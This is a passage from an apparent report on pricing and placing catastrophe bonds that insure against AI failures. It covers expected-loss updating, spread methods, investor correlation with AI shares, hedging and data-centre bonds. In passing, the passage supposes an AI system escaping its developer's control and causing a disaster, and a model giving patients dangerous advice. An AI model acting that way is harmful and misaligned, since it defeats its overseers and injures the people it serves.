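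After each year, the investor uses Bayes' rule to update the weights on the two estimates, multiplying each weight by the probability of that year's result under that estimate. A quiet year multiplies the low estimate's weight by 0.998 and the high estimate's by 0.94, so the weights hardly change.

| What happens | Weight on the 6% estimate | New expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 3.1% |
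| One quiet year | 49% | 3.0% |
| Three quiet years | 46% | 2.8% |
| Ten quiet years | 35% | 2.3% |
| An event in the first year | 97% | 5.8% |

A sponsor that renewed its bond after three quiet years could therefore expect only a slightly lower price. A single event would nearly double the expected loss. The increase might be smaller if developers fixed the fault and made similar faults less likely, but investors would need convincing, because the event would be strong evidence that the optimists had been wrong.

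A fund can't diversify away this uncertainty by buying more AI bonds. Suppose a fund holds 100 AI bonds from different sponsors, and no single event can affect two of them. The fund would expect 3.1 to fail each year, but the true average is either 0.2 or 6, depending on which estimate is right. With 1,000 bonds, the true average would be either 2 or 60, which still differ by a factor of 30.

The shared uncertainty creates a correlation of about 0.028 between any two bonds. Even this small correlation keeps the standard deviation of the fund's yearly loss at or above 2.9% of its principal, almost as much as the expected loss, however many bonds it holds. Waiting doesn't help, because the fund would face the same error every year. The risk would be higher still if one AI failure could trigger several bonds at once.

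### Three ways to turn expected loss into a spread

The simplest method is to multiply the expected loss by a fixed number. Medina and Wei write the price of cover as (1 + τ) times the expected payout, where τ is the extra charge, so a multiple of 4 means τ is 3. This works well enough for similar bonds but poorly for very rare events. With an expected loss of 0.01% and a multiple of 4, investors would receive $80,000 a year for putting $200 million at risk, which few would accept.

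Another method is to increase the probabilities of large losses and then calculate an ordinary average. The best-known version is the Wang transform. If S(x) is the chance that the loss exceeds x, the adjusted chance is:

S*(x) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(S(x)) + λ)

Here Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability, and λ is the market price of risk, meaning how much investors want to be paid for bearing it. For a bond with a 2% chance of a total loss, Φ⁻¹(0.02) is −2.05. Adding a λ of 0.65 gives −1.40, which Φ converts to a probability of 8%. Investors therefore want a spread of 8%, as if a loss were four times as likely as it is.

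Burnecki, Teuerle and Zdeb (2025), in *Modelling and valuation of catastrophe bonds across multiple regions*, applied this transform to bonds covering storms in pairs of US states. A larger risk adjustment, λ, made the bonds worth less to investors, but they concluded that assumptions about how losses in the two states were related mattered more. When losses were correlated, a shortcut based on the bell curve gave prices that were off by up to 40%. They had data on 163 Texas catastrophes, but no one has a reliable loss distribution for AI to apply the transform to.

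The last method sets the spread at the expected loss plus the return that investors want on the capital behind each dollar of cover. If a bond needs a full dollar of collateral and investors want 6% a year on top of the collateral's own return and their expected losses, a 2% expected loss again gives an 8% spread. A reinsurer with well-diversified risks might want 10% but hold only 20 cents of capital per dollar of cover, so it could charge 4%. If it had to hold a full dollar because one AI failure could trigger all its contracts, it would charge 12%.

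All three methods give 8% for an expected loss of 2% in these examples, but they differ greatly if the expected loss changes.

| Expected loss | Multiple of 4 | Wang transform, λ = 0.65 | Capital charge of 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.2% |
| 2% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 3.1% | 12.4% | 11.2% | 9.1% |
| 6% | 24.0% | 18.3% | 12.0% |

The capital charge is probably the most realistic method for very low expected losses, since investors want a reasonable return for locking up money, however safe the investment seems. For higher expected losses, the Wang transform fits cyber bonds better than a fixed multiple does. If each class of Beazley's 2025 bond is assumed to lose either all of its principal or none, the spreads imply a λ between 0.79 and 0.92, even though the multiples range from 5.1 to 8.5. Using the same λ range for an AI bond with a 2% expected loss would give a spread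 of about 10% to 13%, which is a reasonable first guess if investors see AI risk as no stranger than cyber risk.

### The charge for not knowing

Insurers usually charge more when they are unsure of a probability, even if their best estimate is the same. In *Is imprecise knowledge better than conflicting expertise?* (2011), Cabantous and colleagues asked US insurers to price cover for floods, hurricanes and house fires. The insurers charged more when the probabilities were ambiguous than when they were well established. For floods and hurricanes, they also tended to charge more when experts gave conflicting estimates than when experts agreed on a range, although for fires it was the other way round.

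Experts clearly disagree about AI catastrophe risk, so the experiment suggests that sponsors will pay more than the average estimate justifies. But the experiment used familiar hazards, so it can't show how much more, and the insurers who answered its questionnaire didn't risk losing a customer to a cheaper competitor.

Part of this extra charge is rational. A single one-year bond is equally risky whether its chance of a claim is known to be 3.1% or is equally likely to be 0.2% or 6%, but a portfolio is riskier in the second case if all its contracts share the same unknown chance. Suppose a reinsurer sells ten separate $200 million contracts and wants enough capital to pay all claims in at least 99.5% of years. If the chance of a claim on each contract is known to be 3.1%, the reinsurer needs $400 million. If the chance is equally likely to be 0.2% or 6% for all ten, it needs $600 million.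 At a 10% cost of capital, the extra $200 million costs $20 million a year, or 1% of the $2 billion of cover. In this example, a surcharge of about one percentage point is fair, and a much larger one would need another reason.

Competition can push prices down. Trout expects that if the law required only modest AI cover, insurers would compete for market share and loss data, which would offset some of the extra they charge for ambiguity. Before the September 11 attacks, US insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterward, the price per dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. AI cover could likewise be underpriced until the first catastrophe and then become overpriced.

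For large catastrophe cover, insurers so far seem to be charging more because the risk is ambiguous. They mentioned premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit to Trout, far above the 0.05% to 0.5% typical for cyber policies and above the 0.3% to 3% for policies covering faulty technology products. It is hard to infer a probability from that price, because the answer depends on how much insurers charge relative to the expected loss. If they expect to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums, as on ordinary policies, the expected loss is 2.4% to 6% of the limit. If they charge five times the expected loss, as on some catastrophe bonds, it is 1.2% to 2%.

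### Checking the AI Frontiers calculation

The AI Frontiers proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% and a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6. The yearly price is then 2% + (4 to 6) × 2%, or 10% to 14% of the cover. At that price, the $50 million a year from five developers buys about $350 million to $500 million of cover.

The proposal's arithmetic is right, but its definition of the multiple is unusual. The multiple is normally the whole spread divided by the expected loss, which makes the proposal's multiples 5 to 7. The historical range of 2 to 5 that it cites for comparison probably uses the normal definition. Under that definition, multiples of 4 to 6 would give a price of 8% to 12%.

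This matters less than the 2% figure, for which the proposal gives no calculation. The table shows how much cover $50 million a year would buy under other assumptions.

| Expected loss | Multiple, normal definition | Spread | Cover for $50m a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5 to 7 | 1% to 1.4% | $3.6bn to $5bn |
| 2% | 4 to 6 | 8% to 12% | $417m to $625m |
| 2% | 5 to 7 | 10% to 14% | $357m to $500m |
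| 2% | 10.7, as on Beazley's 2024 bonds | 21% | $235m |
| 3.1% | 5 to 7 | 15.5% to 21.7% | $230m to $323m |
| 6% | 5 to 7 | 30% to 42% | $119m to $167m |

The top row is unrealistic, because investors are unlikely to accept a spread of 1% on a new risk. Going by the other rows, $50 million might buy from about $120 million to $625 million of cover.

The proposal also leaves open whether the developers would share the cover. Five separate bonds would provide only about $70 million to $100 million each. If the developers shared a single pool, a failure by any of them could use it up. If each developer independently had a 2% chance of doing so in a given year, the pool's expected loss would be about 9.6% a year, and a price of 10% to 14% would leave investors only about 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points for taking the risk. To keep the pool's expected loss at 2%, each developer's chance would have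 to be about 0.4%.

Even so, 10% to 14% is a sensible range for a bond that really has a 2% expected loss. It roughly matches both the 10.5% spread on the riskiest class of Beazley's 2025 bond and the Wang transform estimate. The $350 million to $500 million figure is much less certain, because it also depends on whether the 2% is right and whether developers are willing to pay.

### Investors in the AI risk bond model

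The AI risk bond proposal derives the return from investors' dislike of risk instead of assuming a multiple. An investor can put one unit of money into a safe asset, which pays back r, or an AI bond, which pays back nothing if there is a disaster (with probability p) and R otherwise. The investor's satisfaction from ending up with w is 1 − e^(−aw), where a higher a means a stronger dislike of risk.

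The safe asset gives a satisfaction of 1 − e^(−ar). The bond gives 1 − e^(−aR) with probability 1 − p and zero otherwise. If the bond were the better choice, investors would buy it until its return fell, so in equilibrium the two must be equal:

1 − e^(−ar) = (1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR))

Solving for the bond's return gives:

R = −(1/a) ln[(e^(−ar) − p) ÷ (1 − p)]

With a safe return of 4% (r = 1.04), a 2% chance of disaster (p = 0.02) and a = 1, R is 1.078. An investor who cared only about the average return would accept r ÷ (1 − p), or 1.061, so risk aversion adds 1.7 percentage points. The full spread over the safe asset is 3.8 points, or 1.9 times the expected loss.

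That is far below the multiples of 5 to 7 in the AI Frontiers calculation. Raising a to about 2.3 would produce a 10% spread. If a were above about 3.8, the expression inside the logarithm would be negative, and no return would be high enough to make investors buy. The formula can therefore describe investors who refuse to buy at any price as well as those who want a higher return.

The main problem is that the model assumes the investor puts everything into one bond. Real funds hold many, and an investor with the same attitude to risk who put only 1% of the money into this bond would accept a return of 1.061, almost exactly the risk-neutral return. Ordinary risk aversion therefore can't explain why a diversified fund would want to be paid five times the expected loss. The likely reasons are things the model leaves out, such as uncertainty about p, the cost of assessing the risk, correlation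 between AI bonds, and the chance that share prices would fall at the same time.

The model also leaves out interest payments and partial losses, and it assumes that no one can influence the market price. The first few AI bonds might have only a handful of buyers, who could bargain hard. The model is of little help in estimating how much less a safer developer would pay.

### What a price or a failed sale would reveal

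Supporters of AI bonds hope the price would be useful information. The AI Frontiers proposal argues that even a failed sale would be informative, because if investors refused to buy at plausible prices, the risk of a catastrophe might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

Investors might refuse for many other reasons. They might distrust the trigger, which Leung and colleagues think is why no AI catastrophe bonds exist. They might find the deal too small to be worth studying or have better offers elsewhere. Suppose a sale would fail 90% of the time if the high estimate of the expected loss, 6%, were right, and 70% of the time if the low estimate, 0.2%, were right. If the two estimates started with equal weight, a failed sale would raise the weight on the high estimate only to 56% and the expected loss from 3.1% to 3.5%. A successful sale would change the expected loss more,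 cutting it to about 1.7%.

Both results would matter only if investors knew something that other people didn't. If a fund had only read the same reports as everyone else, its decision to buy or refuse would add no information.

Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds could reveal the risk, because developers know more about it than outsiders do and assessing it is expensive. They conclude that bonds can't replace setting standards, auditing developers and judging which risks to accept.

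The developers' extra knowledge could also distort the price through adverse selection, where the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy cover. Suppose half of developers have an expected loss of 1% and half have 5%, but investors can't tell them apart. If investors charge three times the average expected loss, everyone pays 9%. Safer developers would pay nine times their own expected loss, so they might drop out. Investors would then realise only the riskier ones were left and raise the price to 15%. That price would be a poor guide to the average risk in the industry.

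Regulators also can't infer the probability of a disaster from a single price, because the price includes a charge for bearing the risk. A spread of 12% could be six times an expected loss of 2% or three times an expected loss of 4%. Regulators would need an independent estimate of either the expected loss or the multiple to work out the other.

Changes in price would probably be more useful. If the spread on one developer's bond rose three points in a week while spreads on other developers' bonds with the same trigger, size and length stayed the same, investors would probably have learned something about that developer. But prices would move this way only if investors traded often and did their own research. On a $20 million holding, discovering that the estimate of expected loss was one percentage point too low would be worth about $200,000 a year, which might not pay for even one serious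 technical assessment.

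## Finding investors willing to hold the risk

Investors may demand a higher spread on an AI bond than on a hurricane bond with the same expected loss, because an AI catastrophe could coincide with a fall in AI shares, which many of them own. Hurricanes rarely have much effect on stock markets.

### Who buys catastrophe bonds, and why

Most of the money belongs to institutions, and specialist managers choose the bonds for them. Pension funds provided $1.26 billion of the $1.4 billion of ILS then held by the London manager Leadenhall Capital Partners, according to Insurance News 24's *Nearly all our ILS assets are pension fund money, investment manager claims*. Newer money has come from wealth managers and from multi-asset managers, who spread their clients' savings across shares, bonds and other investments. Insurance Insider ILS's *The ILS market is shifting into 2.0 mode* attributes to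 these managers most of the catastrophe bond market's growth of about a third in 2023 and 2024, while some institutions were withdrawing.

These investors earn a fairly good return. At an Artemis (2026) roundtable in April, Niraj Patel of the insurer AXA XL put the average spread at about 5.5% and the average expected loss at 2.6%. High-yield corporate bonds, which are loans to riskier companies, paid a spread of about 3% before losses from defaults. Patel's company sponsors catastrophe bonds, so it benefits when investors find them attractive.

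The main attraction of catastrophe bonds is their low correlation with other investments. Hurricanes aren't caused by recessions and seldom cause them, so a small holding of these bonds can make a large portfolio steadier. Speakers at the roundtable said that institutions typically put 2% to 4% of their assets into insurance-linked securities (ILS). Pain (2024), in *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets*, found that ILS investors look for easy resale, low correlation with other assets, high expected returns and a short commitment. An AI bond could offer a high return for a short commitment, but easy resale and low correlation would be difficult to achieve.

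### What happened in 2008 and 2020

Patel said that catastrophe bonds performed well when markets fell, and the record broadly supports this. The S&P 500 lost 37% in 2008, while Swiss Re's index of catastrophe bond returns rose slightly. In early 2020 the S&P 500 fell by about a third in five weeks, but the catastrophe bond index gained over the year.

Both crises also showed how the two markets can fall together. In 2008, collateral guaranteed by Lehman Brothers linked them, and sponsors have since made the collateral safer. In 2020, the pandemic caused both the crash and the losses on the World Bank's pandemic bonds. Those bonds were too small to matter to the wider market, but they are the more relevant precedent for AI, because safer collateral does not help when one event causes losses in both markets.

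Evidence from cyberattacks is somewhat reassuring. Pain describes a study of share prices by Guy Carpenter, a broker that arranges cyber reinsurance. It found that past cyber events such as NotPetya, like large hurricanes, had little lasting effect on the overall market. But those cyber events were far smaller than the disasters that catastrophe bonds cover, and Pain warns that cyber losses and share prices may be more closely linked in extreme cases.

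The link is probably stronger for AI, because the stock market now depends heavily on AI companies. Even AI Frontiers, which supports AI bonds, says that any event severe enough to trigger one would probably make AI shares fall sharply.

### When the bond and the shares fall together

Suppose a pension fund has $1 billion: $600 million in shares, $370 million in safe government debt and $30 million in a catastrophe bond with a 2% yearly chance of a total loss. If a hurricane triggers the bond, the fund loses 3% of its assets. If an AI catastrophe triggers it and shares fall by 30% at the same time, the fund loses $210 million, or 21%.

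The expected loss on the bond is $600,000 a year in both cases. But the fund would miss the $30 million much more after losing $180 million on shares. Economists model this by assuming that an extra dollar is worth more to people with less money. One common formula sets its value at W^(−γ), where W is the share of its wealth that the investor has left and γ measures dislike of risk. If the chance of a total loss is p, the lowest spread the fund should accept is roughly:

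p ÷ (1 − p) × W^(−γ)

The table uses a γ of 4 and ignores the fund's gains in normal years.

| Fall in shares when the bond fails | Fund's total loss | Lowest acceptable spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | $30m | 2.3% |
| 15% | $120m | 3.4% |
| 30% | $210m | 5.2% |
| 50% | $330m | 10.1% |

These spreads include no charge for uncertainty about p, so the differences between them matter more than their levels. A 30% fall in shares adds about 2.9 percentage points to the spread, so the sponsor of a $200 million bond would pay nearly $6 million more each year. Adding those points to the 10% to 13% suggested by cyber bond prices gives about 13% to 16%. This may count part of the charge twice, because cyber bond investors probably worry about correlation already.

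The fund can't avoid the charge by buying less of the bond. Even with a very small holding, it would need a spread of at least 2.0% on the hurricane bond and 4.5% on the AI bond. The AI bond's spread would be higher because shares would still have fallen by the time that bond failed.

A narrower trigger could lower the spread. If shares fell by 30% in only half of the events that triggered the bond, and not at all in the others, the lowest spread in the example would be 3.8% instead of 5.2%. A three-day outage at one AI provider might cost bond investors all their principal without doing much harm to the stock market. An AI system that escaped its developer's control and caused a disaster would be much more likely to do both.

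### Betting against technology shares

AI Frontiers suggests that investors could hold an AI bond while betting against technology shares. Investors usually bet against shares by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and later buying them back to return to the lender. If the price has fallen, the investor keeps the difference.

The proposal doesn't estimate the cost of this hedge, but by a rough calculation it would cost more than the bond earns. Suppose a fund holds $10 million of an AI bond with a 12% spread and a 2% yearly chance of a total loss, and that AI shares would fall by 40% in the catastrophe. The fund would have to short $25 million of those shares to recover its $10 million. Assume AI shares return 10% a year on average, the cash from selling them earns 4%, and borrowing them costs 0.5%. The short position then loses an average of 6.5%, or about $1.6 million,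 a year, while the bond earns an average of only $1.0 million a year above the return on its collateral.

| Shares sold short | Average yearly result | Catastrophe, shares fall 40% | No catastrophe, shares rise 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | gain of $1.0m | loss of $10m | gain of $1.2m |
| $12.5m | gain of $0.2m | loss of $5m | loss of $5.1m |
| $25m | loss of $0.6m | $0 | loss of $11.3m |

The last two columns leave out interest and fees, and the catastrophe column leaves out the spread. A full hedge turns a profitable investment into a losing one, and a good year for AI shares could cost the fund more than it invested in the bond.

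The result depends mostly on the assumed 10% return. If AI shares were overpriced and returned only 4%, the full hedge would cost $125,000 a year. The strategy therefore suits investors who think AI shares are overpriced, but they could bet against the shares without buying the bond.

Put options, which give the right to sell shares at a fixed price, would limit the loss in a good year. If the options paid only for falls beyond 20%, the fund would need to cover $50 million of shares to receive $10 million after a 40% fall. At 3% of the shares' value a year, the options would cost $1.5 million, again more than the spread.

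The hedge could also fail in several ways:

- The bond pays out but shares barely move, as happened after most past cyber events.
- One developer causes the disaster and its rivals' shares rise because they gain its customers.
- The responsible developer is a private company, so the fund has to short other companies instead.
- Shares fall and recover within months, but the bond's losses take years to settle.
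- Shares rise so much before the catastrophe that the fund can't afford to keep the short position open.
- Regulators restrict short selling in the crisis, as US regulators did for financial companies in 2008.

The hedge can protect one investor, but it also leaves investors as a group with the same losses. If the share price falls, the lender of the shares still bears the loss, and so does the buyer to whom the fund sold them. Many of these lenders and buyers are pension funds and other long-term investors, the same kind of institution that buys catastrophe bonds. The hedge is most realistic for hedge funds, which can short shares easily and might accept partial protection.

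### Mandates, trapped money and thin trading

Many ILS funds couldn't buy an AI bond even if they liked the price. Pain found that some funds' mandates, which are their agreements with clients about what they may hold, don't allow cyber risk. Changing a mandate can take a long time, especially if a pension fund's trustees have to approve. Managers with more freedom still worry that clients will withdraw their money after a loss on a risk they hadn't expected to bear. The worry is reasonable because some investors in cyber bonds apparently hadn't realised that an accident such as the CrowdStrike outage could be covered.

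These limits leave few buyers. About 10 to 15 investors took part in the first public cyber bonds, compared with as many as 30 to 40 for a natural catastrophe bond. Some of them were funds run by reinsurers that already had plenty of cyber risk. One person Pain interviewed in 2024 thought ILS funds might eventually put $5 billion to $10 billion into cyber, with $2 billion to $3 billion of issuance more achievable within three years. The long pause in public cyber bonds in 2026 makes even the lower range look optimistic. A small private deal needs fewer buyers, though. The manager MembersCap was the only investor in a 2026 contract that combined natural catastrophe and cyber risk (Evans 2026, *MembersCap launches cat bond fund*).

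Locked-up collateral is a bigger problem for AI than for hurricanes because the claims could take much longer to settle. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into a three-year bond with an 8% spread, and a dispute keeps the money in the trust account for two more years. If the sponsor pays no spread during the delay, the investor forgoes $1.6 million, two-thirds of the spread it earned over the original three years. The investor also can't use the money to buy new bonds after the disaster, when spreads are likely to be highest.

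At the Bermuda roundtable, Laura Taylor of the ILS manager Nephila said trapped collateral was one reason investors had left the natural catastrophe market. Taylor thinks most managers have since dealt with the problem, although Nephila has an interest in reassuring clients. One solution is to pay another company to take over old claims. A Leadenhall fund arranged such a deal with RiverStone in November 2026 (Evans, 2026, *Leadenhall Capital Partners gets ILS fund loss portfolio transfer from RiverStone*). But a buyer of disputed AI claims would have to estimate what courts might award, and would probably want a large discount.

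Investors can also exit by selling their bonds early, but they can't depend on it. Most catastrophe bond investors hold their bonds to maturity, so there is little trading. Pain notes that a seller can usually find a buyer, though perhaps not at a good price when few investors understand the risk. After an AI failure, many holders might want to sell at once, including multi-asset funds that need cash because the shares they hold have fallen. Brad Adderley, a lawyer whose firm advises on catastrophe bonds, said at the roundtable that people had talked about better trading platforms every year, and that some clients had started one but not finished it.

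Investors also depend on outside risk models. Christer Pehrson of Moody's, which sells such models, told the roundtable that "models make markets" and credited its models with opening the market for cyber and terrorism bonds. That is partly a sales pitch, but investors seem reluctant to buy without a model. Leadenhall's chief executive, Luca Albertini, has said that ILS investors suffered from backing unmodelled risks, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *Capital goes away if risks not fully understood*.

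Investors can put too much confidence in an immature model. Pain reports that some early cyber models estimated the US industry's loss in a 1-in-100-year event at more than 550% of yearly premiums. The latest versions of all three main models estimate it at below 300%. In one recent round of updates, two firms raised their estimates for some kinds of attack, while the third removed some of its most severe scenarios. The first models of AI catastrophe losses will probably change at least as much, so a bond's estimated risk could double even if the actual risk stayed the same.

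### What fund managers said in 2026

Albertini argued in September 2026 that funds need the right structure to invest ILS money in cyber, AI and data centres (Willard, 2026, *Deploying ILS capital into cyber, AI, data centres requires right fund structures*). A fund that lets clients withdraw every month can hold hurricane bonds fairly safely. But if it covered AI liability claims that take five years to settle, clients who left early might receive too much or too little, depending on how the manager valued the disputed claims. A closed fund, which returns money only when its contracts end, would avoid this problem, but its clients would want to be paid for waiting.

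Leadenhall earns fees for running funds, so it would gain if new risks required new funds. But Artemis' *Leadenhall cautious on ILS expansion into longer tailed & casualty risks* describes the firm's caution about slow-settling risks in general. Albertini's view is consistent with that caution, which could lose Leadenhall business.

A dedicated fund could also solve the mandate problem, because its clients would know what they were buying. Evans (2026) reports in *Beazley partnered with Integral ILS on new cyber ILS fund platform* that Beazley worked with the manager Integral ILS to set up a cyber fund platform in Bermuda. Beazley needs buyers for its own cyber risk, so the platform is weak evidence of investor demand. An AI fund could work the same way, but it would need enough deals that no single AI model could trigger them all.

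Dinesh Pawar of the ILS manager Twelve Securis gave the clearest warning about correlation at an industry conference in Miami. He said that a large data-centre outage could push down both the shares and the debt of big technology companies, according to Artemis' *Investors show huge interest in data centre risk*. A manager who held the risk would then have to explain to clients why their supposedly uncorrelated investment had fallen with everything else. Pawar also doubted that studying a new risk was worthwhile unless deals came to market regularly. Twelve Securis would earn fees from such deals, which makes these doubts more credible.

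Other managers were more enthusiastic, mostly about data centres. Michael Stahel of LGT thinks ILS investors are well placed to supplement insurers' capacity for data-centre risks (Willard, 2026, *ILS capital providers well positioned to complement re/insurers' data centre needs*). Ethan Powell of Brookmont expects AI to expand the catastrophe bond market, including into data-centre risks (Willard, 2026, *AI to drive catastrophe bond expansion, including into data centre risks*). Both firms manage ILS money and would benefit from a larger market. None of these managers appears to have announced an investment in a bond on harmful AI behaviour.

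### Data-centre bonds cover something else

A data-centre bond would mainly cover physical damage to the buildings and equipment that AI companies use. The bond's investors could lose money if a tornado destroyed a data centre, but they would lose nothing if a model in an undamaged data centre gave thousands of patients dangerous advice. The two kinds of bond overlap when a data centre stops working. Insurance Insider ILS's *ILS market scopes potential for data centre risk transfer* (2026) lists cyberattacks among the events that could be covered, along with storms, floods, earthquakes and wildfires.

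The demand comes from the size of the projects. Aon estimates that one data-centre campus can need more than $10 billion of insurance, and S&P Global's *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* puts the insurable value of the largest sites at $20 billion to $30 billion each. S&P expects owners to keep some of the risk, especially lost income and damage to computer equipment. Gianfranco Lot of Swiss Re said in September that insurers could not meet the demand and that reinsurers already carry about 80% to 85% of the largest risks, according to Artemis' *Data centre opportunity for ILS capital must be effective* (2026). Aon arranges these deals and Swiss Re sells the reinsurance, so both gain when people widely believe that cover is scarce, but S&P has less to gain and reaches a similar conclusion.

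Physical damage to data centres is easier to model than AI behaviour, but investors still find it difficult. Computer chips and other contents now make up 50% to 75% of a data centre's value, and the chips can lose most of their value within a few years. One ILS manager discussed covering data centres at the January 2026 renewals but declined because of doubts about how to model and value the contents. Lost income is also hard to model. A storm could stop a data centre by damaging an electricity substation several miles away, and Adil Imani of Verisk, which sells catastrophe models, warned that the lost income could exceed the damage to the building and its contents.

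No catastrophe bond dedicated to data centres appears to have been completed by the end of November 2026. In March, people in the market expected the first within two years, probably with a parametric trigger. In September, Lot had not seen many sidecars or dedicated infrastructure bonds. Artemis' *Data centre risk transfer news* describes the bonds as still being discussed and designed, although investors already support data centres through other ILS arrangements. *ILS capital can absorb data centre exposures* (Willard, 2026) reported on 1 December that ILS executives thought the market could take on the risk but still saw problems with pricing and concentration.

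### Would data centres bring in new investors?

In the short run, data centres will probably compete with AI bonds for the same money. The manager Euler ILS wants to start with about $1 billion of natural catastrophe cover for data centres, more than the roughly $700 million that AI bonds might raise at first. A manager forced to choose would probably prefer tornado risk, which fits existing mandates and models. Pawar also said that clients tend to treat data centres and cyber as one kind of risk, so a client who had bought one might feel no need for the other.

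Some evidence suggests that new risks can attract extra money. Adam Champion of the broker Price Forbes Re said at the Bermuda roundtable that institutions were starting to buy liability and other non-catastrophe risks with money from outside their usual ILS allocation, which could add up to another 4% of their assets. Brokers are paid to arrange such deals, so Champion may be optimistic. ILS investors have also asked Aon how they can take part in data-centre cover, according to The Royal Gazette.

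Investors who buy bonds covering storm damage won't necessarily buy bonds covering AI failures, which they would have to model separately and might not be allowed to hold. A data-centre bond that included cyberattacks would better test their interest in AI risk than one limited to storms and earthquakes. Its buyers would have to decide what to charge for covering an outage that could also reduce the value of shares they own.
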